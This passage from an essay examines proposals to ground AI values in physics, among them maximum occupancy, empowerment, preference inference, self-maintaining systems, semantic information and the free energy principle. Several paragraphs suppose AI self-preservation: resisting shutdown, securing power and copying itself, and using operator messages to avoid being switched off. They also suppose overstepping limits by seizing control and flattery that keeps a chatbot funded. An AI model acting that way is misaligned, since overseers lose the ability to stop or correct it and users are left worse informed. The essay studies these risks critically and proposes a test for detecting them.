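A later relative drops the force and the invented temperature. In the "maximum occupancy principle" of Ramírez-Ruiz, Grytskyy and colleagues (2022), in *Complex behavior from intrinsic motivation to occupy future action-state path space*, a simulated agent chooses its actions to maximise

V = average of Σ γᵗ (αH_action + βH_state)

H_action is the Shannon entropy of what the agent does at step t, and H_state is the entropy of what happens next, given the action. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later steps count for less, while α and β are weights. A dead agent has only one action, "stay", so its entropy is zero from then on. The formula therefore favours survival without a separate term for it. In one simulation, a mouse lured a cat around an obstacle, clockwise and anticlockwise about equally often, then ran for the food the cat had left unguarded.

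Mylonas and Moreno-Bote (2026), in *Belief-Based Maximum Occupancy Principle and Active Inference*, extended the method to agents that cannot see whether a food source has food until they reach it. Their agent travelled between two sources 13.3 times per thousand steps. A rival agent that minimised expected free energy lived about as long but made the trip 3.8 times. Only the rival needed its designers to specify which states it should prefer.

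But the designers still have to decide which states count as death and which movements count as separate actions. The second decision matters because the formula rewards varied actions whether or not they achieve anything. An agent could score well by flipping a hundred disconnected light switches, if flipping each switch counted as a different action.

The agent's behaviour also depends on weights that the modeller chooses. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues describe a "basic form of altruism" in which an agent can open a fence that confines its pet. The fence is open about half the time when β is 0 and almost always when β equals α. Even then, the formula rewards variety in the pet's position and does not measure its welfare, so the agent would open the fence just as readily for a pet that hated the cold outside.

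### Why keeping options open is not the same as doing good

Having many options is weak evidence of a good purpose, because options are useful for nearly any purpose. A burglar with a master key can reach far more rooms than one without. Someone who has promised to collect a neighbour's child from school at three has fewer ways to spend the afternoon than someone who has made no promise. Breaking the promise would restore those options, but it would be wrong.

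It also matters whose options an AI maximises. If it maximises its own, it has a strong reason to resist being switched off, since that leaves it with a single future. If it maximises its user's options, other people may lose theirs. In *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) give the example of a scheduling assistant that keeps reserving scarce meeting rooms for a manager, which makes it harder for everyone else to meet. They tested the effect in small simulated worlds with a user, a bystander and an assistant that moves boxes. They trained the assistant to increase the user's "empowerment", a measure of how much a person's actions influence what happens later. Depending on the conditions, the bystander had less empowerment in 27% to 96% of the worlds than with a reference assistant that was not trained to help the user.

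An AI could instead maximise everyone's options, but then it needs a rule for adding them up. Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, propose one. They measure a person's power in bits, so someone who can be sure of attaining any one of 8 goals has log₂ 8 = 3 bits. Now compare two people who have 3 bits each with two who have 5 and 1. The simple totals are both 6. With one setting of its inequality parameter, Heitzig and Potham's formula gives

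−log₂(2⁻³ + 2⁻³) = 2

−log₂(2⁻⁵ + 2⁻¹) ≈ 0.91

and so prefers equality by a wide margin. They derive the formula partly from axioms about fairness, one of which is that moving power from a stronger person to a weaker one is an improvement. This is a reasonable thing to believe, and it is a moral belief. The logarithms would work equally well for someone who rejected it.

Even for one person, the range of options available can be a poor measure of what is good for them. A recovering gambler who asks an assistant to block betting sites is choosing to have fewer options. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), which examines how real conversations with AI assistants can disempower people, treats alignment with a person's own values as central to empowerment. That seems to fit the gambler better, but it relies on the person's values, which a physical quantity was meant to replace.

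### "Whatever humans want"

An obvious reply to Tegmark is that humans are physical systems, so what they want is presumably a fact about their brains or behaviour. An AI told to find out what people want and help them get it would then have a goal that refers to something physical, without anyone having to state it in terms of physical quantities such as energy.

Engineers already try something similar with inverse reinforcement learning, in which a program watches a person's behaviour and infers a reward function, a rule that scores each action in each situation by how much the person values it. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that behaviour alone cannot determine which reward function is right. Behaviour depends both on what people want and on how they turn wants into decisions, and an observer sees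 only the behaviour.

Take Clara, who always chooses cake over salad. At least three accounts fit.

| What the options are worth to Clara | How she decides | What she chooses |
|---|---|---|
| Cake 1, salad 0 | Takes whatever is worth most | Cake |
| Cake −1, salad 0 | Takes whatever is worth least | Cake |
| Cake 0, salad 0 | Takes cake, whatever it is worth | Cake |

An assistant planning Clara's birthday would serve cake under the first account and salad under the second. Under the third, it would have no reason to serve anything. Watching more meals won't show which account is right, because all three predict that Clara will choose cake every time. Armstrong and Mindermann even assume that the observer already knows what the person would do in every possible situation.

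They proved that for any behaviour and any reward function, some decision rule leads from the reward function to the behaviour. The proof takes one line, because the rule can ignore the reward and produce the behaviour regardless. Clara might therefore want to own a lighthouse above all else and be very bad at pursuing that goal.

### Why simplicity does not help

The three accounts in the table are almost equally simple, so the usual scientific preference for the simplest explanation gives little reason to choose between them. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes both the goal and the decision rule. Any such program can also generate Clara's behaviour, so it can't be much shorter than the shortest program for the behaviour alone. All three accounts are close to that minimum, because each needs only that behaviour program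 and a few extra lines. For the third account, those lines amount to "she wants nothing and does this".

The first account looks sensible for a single meal, but over a whole life it implies that every action was exactly what Clara wanted, including sending an embarrassing email to the wrong person. A realistic account has to identify her mistakes, which takes more detail. In one experiment on "anchoring", the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A program that separates Clara's wants from her biases would have to include many such facts. Armstrong and Mindermann argue, but don't prove, that it would be longer than the absurd programs.

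They do show that simplicity cannot distinguish a goal from its opposite. If we reverse both the reward and the decision rule, as in going from the first row of the table to the second, the behaviour stays the same and the program grows by little more than two minus signs. (All of this assumes a reasonable programming language. One could design a language in which the correct account of Clara is the single character 0, but only by knowing the correct account already.)

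Armstrong and Mindermann call their result an instance of Hume's is-ought problem, with behaviour as the "is" and the reward function as the "ought", but the comparison is only partly right. "Clara wants cake" describes Clara, and someone could accept it without thinking that anyone ought to give her cake. The theorem shows that inferring what someone wants from their behaviour requires a view about what counts as deciding well. Whether people should get what they want is a separate question, as the example of the robot that picks locks for a burglar shows.

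### Ways round the theorem

Armstrong and Mindermann propose adding "normative assumptions" about which goals are likely and what roughly rational behaviour looks like. People often agree when they judge what someone wants, so they must share some of these assumptions. One such assumption, that people are not systematically trying to defeat their own aims, would rule out the second account of Clara. Another, that sincere regret counts against a choice, could support a fourth account, in which she prefers salad but gives in to temptation.

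Hardly anybody would dispute the first assumption, so the theorem is less alarming in practice than it sounds. The second is harder, because sensible people differ on whether Clara eats cake because she loves it or out of weakness. Armstrong and Mindermann cite evidence that Americans and Indians explain the same behaviour differently. An AI that had to decide would be applying somebody's view of how Clara ought to eat.

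Another approach is to accept a partial answer. Many programs model people as choosing noisily, with probabilities proportional to the exponential of each option's value. If Clara picks cake over salad 90% of the time, the value of cake is then ln(0.9/0.1), or about 2.2 units, higher than that of salad. Some of what remains unknown may be harmless, since doubling every value, for example, doesn't change which option she prefers. Other gaps close with more observation, such as whether she would choose soup over both. But the noise has to be random. If the canteen keeps the cake at eye level and hides the salad at the back, the 2.2 units partly reflect the placement of the food as well as Clara's preferences.

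Heitzig and Potham avoid inferring anyone's actual goals because their AI tries to keep a wide range of possible goals achievable. However, they take as given a model of the decision rule people would use to act on each goal. People's behaviour doesn't determine this rule, just as it doesn't determine their goals.

The theorem is about behaviour, and brains contain more evidence than behaviour does. Armstrong and Mindermann describe a poker player, Alice, who holds a very strong hand and decides to match Bob's bet. She may want his money and have worked out from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may be in love with him, have inferred from his confidence that he has an even better hand, and want to flatter him by losing. These opposite goals lead to the same move. If Alice were a program, we could read the code and see whether it estimates her chances from the cards or from Bob's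 manner, and whether it bets when her chances are good or bad.

This is probably the best hope for someone who wants human goals to be physical facts. Two people who behave identically can still differ physically, so the theorem does not refute supervenience. But reading Alice's code works only if a variable labelled "probability of winning" represents that probability, and neurons have no labels. Neuroscientists may well find out which activity represents what, but they would then have to determine which of a smoker's conflicting states, the craving or the resolution to quit, is what the smoker *really* wants. A better scanner probably could not settle that.

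Even if it did, an AI whose goal was to satisfy people's wants could still succeed by changing those wants, as Großmann warned. Armstrong and Mindermann note the related danger that an AI could often serve an irrational person's preferences better by taking control away from that person.

### Can anyone specify harm completely?

A more modest plan is to leave goals alone and forbid harm. Young (2025), in *What is Harm?*, argues that no specification of harm can be complete, and states this as a theorem:

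I(O; I) < H(O)

H(O) is the Shannon entropy of the true classification of situations as harmful or harmless. I(O; I) is the amount of that entropy the specification accounts for. Young's proof is that the truth about harm is external to the specification, so it must contain information the specification lacks, just as a territory contains more than any map of it.

The proof comes close to assuming its conclusion. Suppose an external judge rules that electric shocks above 50 volts are harmful and nothing else is. If half of all cases are above 50 volts, H(O) is 1 bit. The specification "above 50 volts" accounts for the whole bit even though the judge is still external, so being external doesn't make the judge's rulings impossible to copy. Young could reply that real harm is nothing like this, which is true, but then the conclusion would depend on facts about harm and not on information theory.

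Young also suggests estimating H(O) from how much people disagree when they label cases, and gives a hypothetical example of 1,000 medical emergencies with an entropy of 0.8 bits, of which an AI system captures 0.4. But disagreement is a different quantity from the entropy of the classification. If every doctor agreed on which 500 of the 1,000 cases were harmful, there would be no disagreement, and the entropy would be one bit.

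Young's examples are more persuasive than the theorem. Chemotherapy can harm one patient and save another's life. A hospital that can treat either five people with moderate injuries or one with severe injuries might treat the five to minimise total harm, or the one to minimise the worst harm to any individual. An engineer could program either rule into a machine exactly, but the hospital would still have to choose between them, and people who fully understand both rules may disagree about which to use.

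## Norms from staying alive: self-maintaining systems and semantic information

Some philosophers and biologists think physics can explain why a patient can be harmed and a pebble can't. A living thing falls apart unless its parts do certain things, so those parts can succeed or fail by a standard that no designer, user or scientist had to supply. This is probably the strongest argument that physics already contains something normative.

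### Two ways to last

In *Interactive Knowing*, the philosopher Bickhard distinguishes two ways for something to be stable. An atom sits in an "energy well", so it keeps its form, even in isolation, unless enough energy arrives to disrupt it. A living cell is far from thermodynamic equilibrium, the state in which temperatures and concentrations have evened out and nothing more happens. It has to keep exchanging energy and materials with its surroundings, because if it is sealed off, it drifts to equilibrium and dies.

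Christensen and Bickhard, in *The Process Dynamics of Normative Function*, compare splitting a rock with cutting a cell. If you split a rock, you get two smaller rocks, and neither does any work to repair itself. If you cut a cell at an arbitrary point, you usually don't get two cells, because the processes that held it together stop.

Some systems far from equilibrium, such as a reaction that a chemist feeds with pumps, depend entirely on outside help. Others help to maintain themselves. A candle flame keeps itself hot enough to burn, melts and vaporises its own wax, and draws in fresh oxygen. But burning is all it can do, whereas a bacterium can change its behaviour to suit the conditions. It keeps swimming while the sugar around it is increasing, and tumbles into a new direction when the sugar decreases. Swimming the wrong way makes it worse off, so it can make a mistake.

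On Bickhard's account, a process serves a function for a system when it helps keep that system far from equilibrium. A failure is more serious when more of the other processes rely on the one that failed. Christensen and Bickhard point out that heart failure stops the metabolism of every cell, while a short-sighted monkey may get by if it listens carefully and watches its companions.

The main rival theory defines functions by evolutionary history. On that view, hearts have the function of pumping blood because natural selection favoured hearts that pumped. Bickhard imagines a lion that pops into existence and matches a lion in the zoo molecule for molecule. The new lion has no ancestors, so the historical theory implies that its heart has no function, although it pumps just as well. If functions depend only on a system's current state, both hearts have a function. This result favours Bickhard's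 theory here, since a physical definition should presumably treat physically identical lions alike.

### Closure of constraints

Mossio, Saborido and Moreno (2009), in *An Organizational Account of Biological Functions*, turned the idea into an explicit definition. A trait has a function in a system if and only if it meets three conditions:

1. The trait helps to maintain the system's organisation.
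2. That organisation helps to produce and maintain the trait.
3. The system produces different structures that contribute to its maintenance in different ways.

The heart counts as having a function because it keeps the body alive by pumping blood, and the body builds and feeds the heart. Oxygen also keeps the body alive, but the body doesn't make it, so oxygen is useful without having a function.

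Mossio and colleagues call the loop between the first two conditions "organisational closure" and derive norms from it. The system exists only because of the effects of its own activity, so that activity matters to the system itself. The conditions under which the system can exist are then the norms for what it does.

In 2015 Mossio and the biologist Maël Montévil refined the loop into "closure of constraints". A constraint channels a process without being used up by it while the process lasts. An enzyme, for example, speeds up a reaction and comes out unchanged. Constraints eventually wear out, so something has to rebuild them. A system has closure of constraints when each of its constraints is rebuilt by processes that depend on other constraints in the system.

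*Is the Emergence of Life an Expected Phase Transition* (2024) illustrates this with three constraints, A, B and C, which direct the energy released by three processes into work that builds A, B and C. A car also contains constraints, such as the cylinders that make burning fuel push the pistons, but it does not build its own cylinders. *A heterogenetic theory of living systems* (2026) describes closure as a fixed-point condition, meaning that the work done by the network of constraints produces the same network.

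In *Beyond fatalism*, Merlo and Barandiaran (2024) argue that thermodynamics limits what organisms can do, but organisms set their own goals. This differs from the e/acc founders' appeal to dissipative adaptation. Merlo and Barandiaran respond to a claim that nature always dissipates energy by the fastest available route, which its proponent illustrated with a house losing heat through an open window. They reply that no temperature difference will unlatch the window, and that people build houses to keep heat in. Organisms likewise store energy for later use.

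### How much information does staying alive take?

Shannon's theory measures how strongly two things are correlated, whether or not the correlation matters to anyone. In *Semantic information, autonomous agency, and nonequilibrium statistical physics*, Kolchinsky and Wolpert (2018) try to measure the information that matters to a system. They define "semantic information" as the information about its environment that a system needs to keep existing.

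They first choose a system X, an environment Y and a period τ. They then define the system's viability as its negative entropy at the end of the period:

V = Σ p(x) log₂ p(x)

where p(x) is the probability that the system is in state x. A system spread over many possible states has low viability. Next they compare what actually happens with a scrambled version, in which the starting probabilities p(x, y) become p(x)p(y). Each state of the system and each state of the environment is as likely as before, but neither is any guide to the other. The value of the information is the difference:

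ΔV = V(actual) − V(scrambled)

If we swap rocks between fields, they are no more likely to crumble within a year, so ΔV is close to zero. Moving hurricanes to other stretches of warm ocean makes little difference to whether they last the next hour. But birds that have hidden food for the winter will often starve if we move them to a different forest, because they no longer know where any food is.

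Kolchinsky and Wolpert also simulated a simple forager, and most of the result can be worked out by hand. The forager starts in the middle of a row of five squares, numbered 1 to 5. Food is equally likely to be on any of them, and the forager eats if it gets within one square of the food. At the start it knows exactly where the food is, which takes log₂ 5, or about 2.32 bits. But food on squares 2, 3 and 4 is already within reach, so telling those squares apart is useless. The forager only needs to know whether the food is on square 1, on square 5 or somewhere in between:

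−(0.2 log₂ 0.2 + 0.2 log₂ 0.2 + 0.6 log₂ 0.6) ≈ 1.37 bits

The semantic information is therefore 1.37 bits, and the other 0.95 bits are meaningless to the forager.

Scrambling everything makes the forager head for a random square. The food is on an end square two-fifths of the time. If it is on square 1, a forager heading for square 1 or 2 will eat, but one heading for 3, 4 or 5 will starve. The same is true at the other end. So 2/5 × 3/5, or 24%, of foragers starve, whereas none did before.

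The loss in the simulation, measured by entropy, was 22.1 bits. Most of this comes from Kolchinsky and Wolpert's choice to give the dead state an entropy of 100 bits. If they had chosen 1,000 bits, the value of the information would have been roughly ten times as high. They had a good reason to choose a large number, since there are many more ways of being dead than alive. By one estimate, only about one in 2⁴⁶'⁰⁰⁰'⁰⁰⁰ possible arrangements of the atoms in an *E. coli* bacterium is a living bacterium.

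Information can also have negative value. In another simulation, the foragers moved away from the food they knew about, so they would have done better without the information, and ΔV was −13.7 bits. Kolchinsky and Wolpert consider this a strength of the measure, because a theory of meaning should allow for mistakes.

The value of a bit has little to do with the energy needed to acquire it. Suppose a hamburger containing a million joules is in one of two places, and there is time to visit only one. Learning which place takes one bit, which requires at least the Landauer bound in energy. Someone who guesses instead misses out on half a million joules on average, which is over 10²⁶ times the Landauer bound at room temperature.

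### Who decides what counts as surviving?

Negative entropy is an imperfect measure of survival. A mouse frozen in liquid nitrogen has less entropy than a live one. Kolchinsky and Wolpert note that a human and a rhinoceros both have low entropy, so the measure wouldn't detect one turning into the other. They consider low entropy necessary but not sufficient for self-maintenance. An alternative measure is the probability that the system stays within its "viability set", the states in which it can still maintain itself. The free energy principle, a theory from neuroscience, also starts from the idea that living things keep to a limited range of states. But someone has to specify the viability set, which is extremely hard even for a bacterium. Kolchinsky and Wolpert say that the scientist chooses the viability function, though they hope it may eventually be possible to derive one from the system's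 dynamics.

In *Semantic information in a model of resource gathering agents* (2023), Sowinski, Carroll-Nellenback and colleagues simulated a forager that moves around a square, burns fuel and turns towards any food it detects. They scrambled its information by adding noise to its sensor, and measured viability by the forager's expected lifetime. A little noise made almost no difference, but above a threshold the lifetime fell sharply. Geometry explains why there would be a threshold. If the forager spots food ten metres away and can grab anything within one metre of its path, it still gets the food when its heading is off by up to about 6 degrees.

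Sowinski and colleagues say that viability in their model comes from the forager's own dynamics, unlike the utility functions economists impose from outside. *The Physics of Life*, a review by Bartlett, Eckford and colleagues (2025), takes the same view. It covers similar thresholds in a toy planet regulated by its biosphere and in networks of oscillators, and proposals for experiments on synthetic cells. Kolchinsky is an author of all three papers, so the change of emphasis is a little surprising.

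Both descriptions are partly right. Once we decide to measure lifetime, how much of it the forager loses to a noisy sensor is an objective fact about the model. But Sowinski and colleagues chose to measure lifetime, which they call an obvious choice among several. They could also reasonably have counted offspring, which could have ranked two foragers differently.

The choice matters more when researchers apply the measure to things that aren't alive. *Semantic Information in MC* (2024) applies it to a bacterium following a chemical trail, where survival is a natural standard. *On Drug Delivery System Parameter Optimisation via Semantic Information Theory* (2025) widens the definition to information a system needs "to achieve its goal or maintain its existence". People gave the drug delivery system its goal of treating a patient, so the wider definition brings back the outside standard that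 Kolchinsky and Wolpert set out to avoid. *What does it mean for a system to compute?* (2025) extends the approach to computations, valuing them by how much they improve an agent's later viability. It also leaves open which kind of viability is relevant.

### The flame

A candle flame maintains itself, so these accounts seem to imply that it has norms. Mossio and colleagues accept that flames and hurricanes have organisational closure but deny that their parts have functions. Everything in a flame contributes to the same overall pattern, so the flame fails the third condition.

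This deals with the problem for functions but not for norms, because Mossio and colleagues derive norms from closure alone. A candle flame would therefore be subject to norms, and blowing it out would make it fail by its own standard. We could accept this, but then being subject to a norm is much less significant than it sounded.

Closure of constraints is harder to achieve. *Studying self-organisation across the biosphere with process-enablement graphs* (2024) reports that candles and tornadoes have closure of processes, in which each process helps to bring about another, but do not necessarily have closure of constraints. *Life as Plasmas* (2026) describes closure as the step "from a flame to a cell". The philosopher Justin Garson objects that even this stricter definition fits many simple things that don't seem to be alive. One reply, in *closure of constraints as a theoretical model*,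 is that closure is a model built for generality. That makes its fit with some non-living systems less worrying, but it also makes closure less useful for deciding which things have norms.

Kolchinsky and Wolpert's measure probably does better with the flame. If we moved a lit candle to another room with similar air, it would burn just as well, so like the hurricane, it needs almost no information about its surroundings to keep going.

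### The parasite

Bickhard notes that a parasite's heartbeat is functional for the parasite and dysfunctional for its host. He doesn't see this as a problem because he defines functions relative to a system. That is a fair reply if the aim is to explain biology. A hookworm needs to grip the gut wall, so a grip that slips is a bad grip for the worm.

But a doctor can understand all this and still prescribe a drug that paralyses the worm. Knowing what the worm needs lets the doctor choose a drug that works. A norm for a system is a standard by which that system does well or badly, and it doesn't follow that anyone else has a reason to help it do well.

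Bickhard writes that the world has an "interest" in a self-maintaining system's existence, meaning that the world goes differently depending on whether the system survives. He avoids claiming that the system necessarily has an interest in its own existence. But whether a boulder rolls into a river also changes how the world goes, and that difference gives nobody a reason to push the boulder or hold it back.

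He also argues against Hume. As he reconstructs it, the case for the is-ought gap assumes that any new word in a conclusion must have an explicit definition. We could then replace "ought" with its definition, and repeat this until only the factual words of the premises remained. Bickhard replies that words can also be defined implicitly, which leaves no explicit definition to substitute. The mathematician David Hilbert, for example, defined points and lines only through axioms relating them, so anything that satisfies the axioms counts as points and lines.

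This may defeat that argument for the gap, but it doesn't show how to derive an "ought" from an "is". If axioms define "ought" implicitly, they contain the word "ought", and anyone who doubts the conclusion can doubt the axioms. In first-order logic, a theorem by Evert Beth also shows that if axioms fix exactly what a new term applies to, given the old terms, then the new term has an explicit definition after all. If they don't fix it, they leave some questions about what one ought to do unanswered. And Poincaré's argument that premises in the indicative never yield a command doesn't rely on definitions.

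### The mother spider

Mothers of the black lace-weaver spider let their young eat them alive. If we treat the mother as the system, her information about her hungry young would have negative value on Kolchinsky and Wolpert's measure, because it makes her less likely to persist. The same was true of the foragers that avoided food, but nothing seems to have gone wrong with the spider.

Mossio and colleagues discuss a milder version of this problem. Reproductive organs don't maintain the animal that has them, so they have no function with respect to that animal. Mossio and colleagues suggest that such organs have functions in a larger self-maintaining system, such as a lineage, which produces the individuals that maintain it. In 2009 they admitted that a theory of these larger systems did not yet exist. Saborido, Mossio and Moreno (2011) developed the reply in *Biological Organization and Cross-Generation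 Functions*, arguing that functions within and across generations help to maintain the same organisation.

The spider's sacrifice makes sense as a contribution to a lineage. But this means the spider belongs to at least two systems whose norms conflict, and there may be many more, since Christensen and Bickhard count species and even cities as self-maintaining. To decide what the spider *should* do, we would have to decide which system takes priority. Kolchinsky and Wolpert suggest that scientists could choose the boundaries and the timescale that maximise a measure of semantic information. This might be a good way to find agents in a large body of data, but it would be a strange way to settle conflicts of interest, because it would favour whichever system depended most on the information it had.

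Human cases are harder still. A childless firefighter who dies rescuing an elderly stranger does nothing for their own survival or lineage, and almost nothing for the survival of the species, yet most people would call the rescue one of the best things a person can do.

### What alignment gains

These accounts give alignment researchers a physical description of what helps a system persist, provided someone has defined the system and what counts as persisting. They go further than Ostwald or the e/acc founders did, because they explain why a bacterium can succeed or fail and a pebble can't. But what helps an AI system persist may not be good for people.

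A language model in a data centre doesn't repair its own chips or find its own electricity, so on these accounts it has few norms of its own, but it can still be badly misaligned. An AI that secured its own power supply and copied itself to new machines would have norms in the full sense, and it would meet them best by preventing anyone from switching it off.

The loop can also include people. Mossio and colleagues allow that the sound of a heartbeat could have a secondary function, because it helps doctors keep the patient alive. By the same reasoning, if a chatbot's flattery keeps customers paying for the servers it runs on, the flattery helps maintain the chatbot. Flattery might then count as one of the chatbot's functions, while leaving its users worse informed.

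We could instead tell an AI to maximise the persistence of people. It would then have a reason to stop them from climbing mountains, and to keep patients on life support after they had asked to die. If it measured persistence by negative entropy, it might prefer to freeze people.

The scrambling test could be more useful. Suppose an AI agent can read messages about when its operators plan to shut it down, and in some runs researchers replace those messages with ones from unrelated runs. If the agent stays running longer when the messages are accurate, it is probably using them to avoid shutdown. The researchers would learn this without asking the agent about its goals, but they would still have to decide whether it should have allowed the shutdown.

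## Free energy and the physical make-up of an agent: Kiefer's proposal for deep alignment

The free energy principle, developed by the neuroscientist Karl Friston, also starts from systems that stay within a limited range of states. It describes them as if they predicted their surroundings and acted to make the predictions come true. The philosopher Alex Kiefer uses the principle to argue that only some kinds of physical system can value anything. If he is right, today's AI systems have no values and so can't share human ones.

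### How perception and action lower free energy

The principle sorts the world into four sets of states. For a lizard on a wall, the external states include whether it is in the sun, and the sensory states include how warm its skin is. The internal states are in its brain, and the active states are in its muscles. The sensory and active states together form a "Markov blanket", which means once we know the blanket's state, the internal and external states carry no further information about each other.

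In a simplified version of the formula that Biehl, Pollock and Kanai (2020), in *A Technical Critique of Some Parts of the Free Energy Principle*, examine, variational free energy is

F = −ln p(s) + Σ q(x) ln [q(x) / p(x | s)]

Here, s is what the lizard senses and x is the state of the outside world. The first term is the "surprise", which is high when the sensation is improbable under the lizard's model. In the second term, q is the lizard's current guess about the world and p(x | s) is the best guess given the sensation. This term is zero when the two match and positive otherwise.

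Suppose the lizard's model gives an 80% chance of being in the sun. Its skin feels warm 90% of the time in the sun and 10% of the time in the shade, so warmth has a 74% chance under the model. Now the lizard is in the shade and feels cold, but it still guesses 80% for sun. Its free energy is about 1.86 nats. Perception lowers this to 1.35 nats by revising the guess to 31%. Revising the guess further can't lower free energy any more, because feeling cold is still improbable under the model. But if the lizard walks into the sun, feels warm and updates its guess, its free energy falls to 0.30 nats. Researchers call this combination of perception and action "active inference".

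The lizard walks into the sun only because its model gives sun a probability of 80%. If the model gave 80% to shade instead, the lizard could reach the same 0.30 nats by sitting in the cold shade. The formula represents preferences as expectations, and it works equally well whatever those expectations are.

### Preferring whatever usually happens

Friston, Da Costa and Parr (2020), in *Some interesting observations on the free energy principle*, describe a system's expected states, or goal states, as encoded in its steady-state density, which is roughly how often the system is in each state over the long run. This comes close to saying that a system prefers the states it is usually in.

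If a man is in pain 95 days out of 100, the surprise of a painful day is −ln 0.95, or about 0.05 nats, and the surprise of a painless day is about 3 nats. On this measure, he should avoid painless days. A defender could reply that what matters is the expectations of a healthy human body, but then someone has to choose the healthy body as the reference, and the man's own physical history doesn't determine that choice. Engineers face the same choice when they write expectations into an active inference agent's model, as Friston and colleagues explain.

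The principle is also extremely broad. Friston and colleagues apply it to "anything that exists", provided it has a Markov blanket. The philosophers Matteo Colombo and Cory Wright complained in 2018 that its status was unclear, since people had called it a postulate, a natural law and an imperative. Byrnes, in *Why I'm not into the Free Energy Principle*, calls it an unfalsifiable tautology and says that its proponents accept this. A tautology can still be useful, since every mathematical theorem is one in the same sense. *A reply to Byrnes on the Free Energy Principle* argues that none of his objections is both valid and strong, and compares active inference to Newtonian mechanics, which remains useful despite its limits. But the principle describes a nurse and a poisoner equally well, so it gives no reason to prefer the nurse.

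### Does the mathematics hold?

Biehl and colleagues found that papers had defined the Markov blanket in two ways. Under one definition, internal and external states do not influence each other directly; under the other, they are statistically independent given the blanket. Neither definition implies the other. They also gave a counterexample to the original "free energy lemma", which was supposed to show that such systems behave as if they were minimising free energy. They left open whether someone could repair the argument, and noted that their criticisms do not affect models that assume an agent of this kind.

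Friston and colleagues replied that some of these observations were correct but that none contradicted the principle. They said the principle applies only when a statistical blanket arises from sparse connections between states, a condition that early versions had not made explicit. This answers the counterexamples but makes the principle narrower.

Researchers disagree about how narrowly the free energy principle applies. In *How particular is the physics of the free energy principle?*, Aguilera, Millidge and colleagues (2021) examined simple linear systems and found that the principle's conditions held only for a very small range of parameters. To meet them, the systems needed a symmetry between perception and action that is unusual in living things. The sun warms a lizard, for example, without the lizard noticeably warming the sun. They also objected that the principle describes average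 rates of change, from which we may learn little about what an individual does. Even if organisms maximise fitness on average, for example, we can't infer from this where one lizard will go next.

Heins and Da Costa (2022), in *Sparse coupling and Markov blankets*, accept that sparse connections do not guarantee a blanket, and derive the conditions under which they produce one. Blankets become more likely in large systems if each part interacts only with its neighbours, but whether realistic systems meet the conditions is still unknown. *One person's modus ponens* (2022) also argues that blankets are very likely in systems with many dimensions, though it relies on a result about "soft" blankets, which do not fully separate a system from its surroundings.

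Philosophers disagree about what the mathematics describes. van Es (2020), in *Living models or life modelled?*, argues that the models are tools for scientists and that we shouldn't assume organisms use them. Andrews (2021), in *The math is not the territory*, thinks that the principle is a mathematical structure that scientists can interpret in different ways, and that both fans and critics have mostly misjudged it. Ramstead, Sakthivadivel and Friston (2022), in *On the Map-Territory Fallacy Fallacy*, reply that scientists can legitimately model a system as if it modelled its surroundings without confusing the map with the territory.

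Resolving these disputes would not be enough to define value. Even a flawless proof would show only that a system acts as if it expects certain states, and we would still have to ask whether those states are good.

### Kiefer's argument

Kiefer (2025), in *On the possibility of deep alignment*, asks what an AI would need in order to value anything. By "deep" alignment he means alignment in what drives a system, not just in how it behaves.

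1. Motivation is the maximisation of entropy under constraints.
2. A system is motivated in this way only if its thermodynamics directly carries out its thinking.
3. Digital computers do not meet this condition.
4. Digital agents therefore have no real motivation and value nothing.
5. Alignment with them can only be shallow.

The first step builds on the formula for free energy in physics, F = U − TS. A system at a fixed temperature that minimises F balances low energy against high entropy. If it has two options and one has kT more energy than the other, it will take the lower-energy option about 73% of the time. The energies act as constraints, which Kiefer compares to knowledge and habits. He sees entropy as the source of spontaneous activity, including curiosity and the ability to change one's own goals. He treats causal entropy and maximum occupancy as versions of the same idea.

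The second step makes this more physical than most uses of the free energy principle. If we simulate the lizard on an ordinary computer, its variational free energy is 1.86 nats however hot the chip gets. In the kind of system Kiefer has in mind, variational and thermodynamic free energy are the same quantity in different units, so at 300 K the 1.86 nats would be about 7.7 × 10⁻²¹ joules. But it is a big assumption that brains work like this. A brain's thermodynamic free energy includes the chemical energy in its sugar, which presumably isn't a belief about anything, so someone would have to specify which part of the energy corresponds to variational free energy.

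For the third step, Kiefer points out that digital circuits work by suppressing random fluctuations. He compares a program to a sign made of burning letters. The message depends on the shape of the letters, and anything else that glows could replace the fire. In a living thing, he thinks, fluctuations in the physical parts help produce its decisions. He links this to "mortal computation", Geoffrey Hinton's term for computation in which the software cannot outlive its hardware.

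Kiefer argues that the lack of real motivation also explains reward hacking, such as the Roomba's driving backwards. Such a robot has no reason to do anything else, while a person can notice a bad habit and decide to change what they want. But people also take drugs that stimulate the brain's reward system, so real motivation does not prevent reward hacking. Kiefer reasonably calls such behaviour pathological in humans, but this judgement relies on a view about which human goals are healthy.

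It is also unclear why the source of the randomness should matter so much. If engineers replaced a chatbot's software random numbers with numbers from thermal noise in a circuit, its replies would be as varied and helpful as before. Kiefer mentions such a swap as a first step towards mortal computation, and says that in living things the randomness pervades the whole system. That difference may be important, but he gives no experiment showing that it determines whether a system cares.

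Even if digital agents value nothing, shallow alignment can be useful. An insulin pump doesn't care about its user, but engineers have tested it, so the user can rely on it. Kiefer's worry is more serious for a general AI system that will face situations nobody tested, because good behaviour in the tests may not carry over. Real motivation wouldn't guarantee good behaviour in those situations either, since people have it and still betray each other.

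### From openness to change to moral agency

In his last section, Kiefer argues that openness to change may provide the core of moral agency. On his account, a creature tries to preserve its own form because evolution has placed constraints on it, but the underlying drive towards entropy is not directed at preserving that form. He says that preserving a structure rigidly, whatever the consequences, is characteristic of cancer. He concludes that selflessness is more basic than selfishness.

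But love is also a constraint in this sense, because it closes off options just as the promise to collect a neighbour's child does. If an agent can help a stranger, ignore them or hurt them, its entropy is highest, at about 1.10 nats, when it does each a third of the time. An agent that always helps has an entropy of zero. Kiefer would object that entropy does more than add randomness, because it operates within the constraints of the agent's model of the world. But then the constraints, rather than entropy, stop the agent from hurting people, and we need an account of which constraints are good.

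Kiefer next appeals to G. E. Moore, who argued that a purely factual description of a situation always leaves open whether it is good. Since entropy measures how much a description leaves open, Kiefer suggests that it could be the source of value. This argument uses "open" in two senses. If we don't know how many coins are in a jar, we are missing a fact, and counting the coins reduces the entropy to zero. But Moore's question is supposed to stay open even after we have all the facts.

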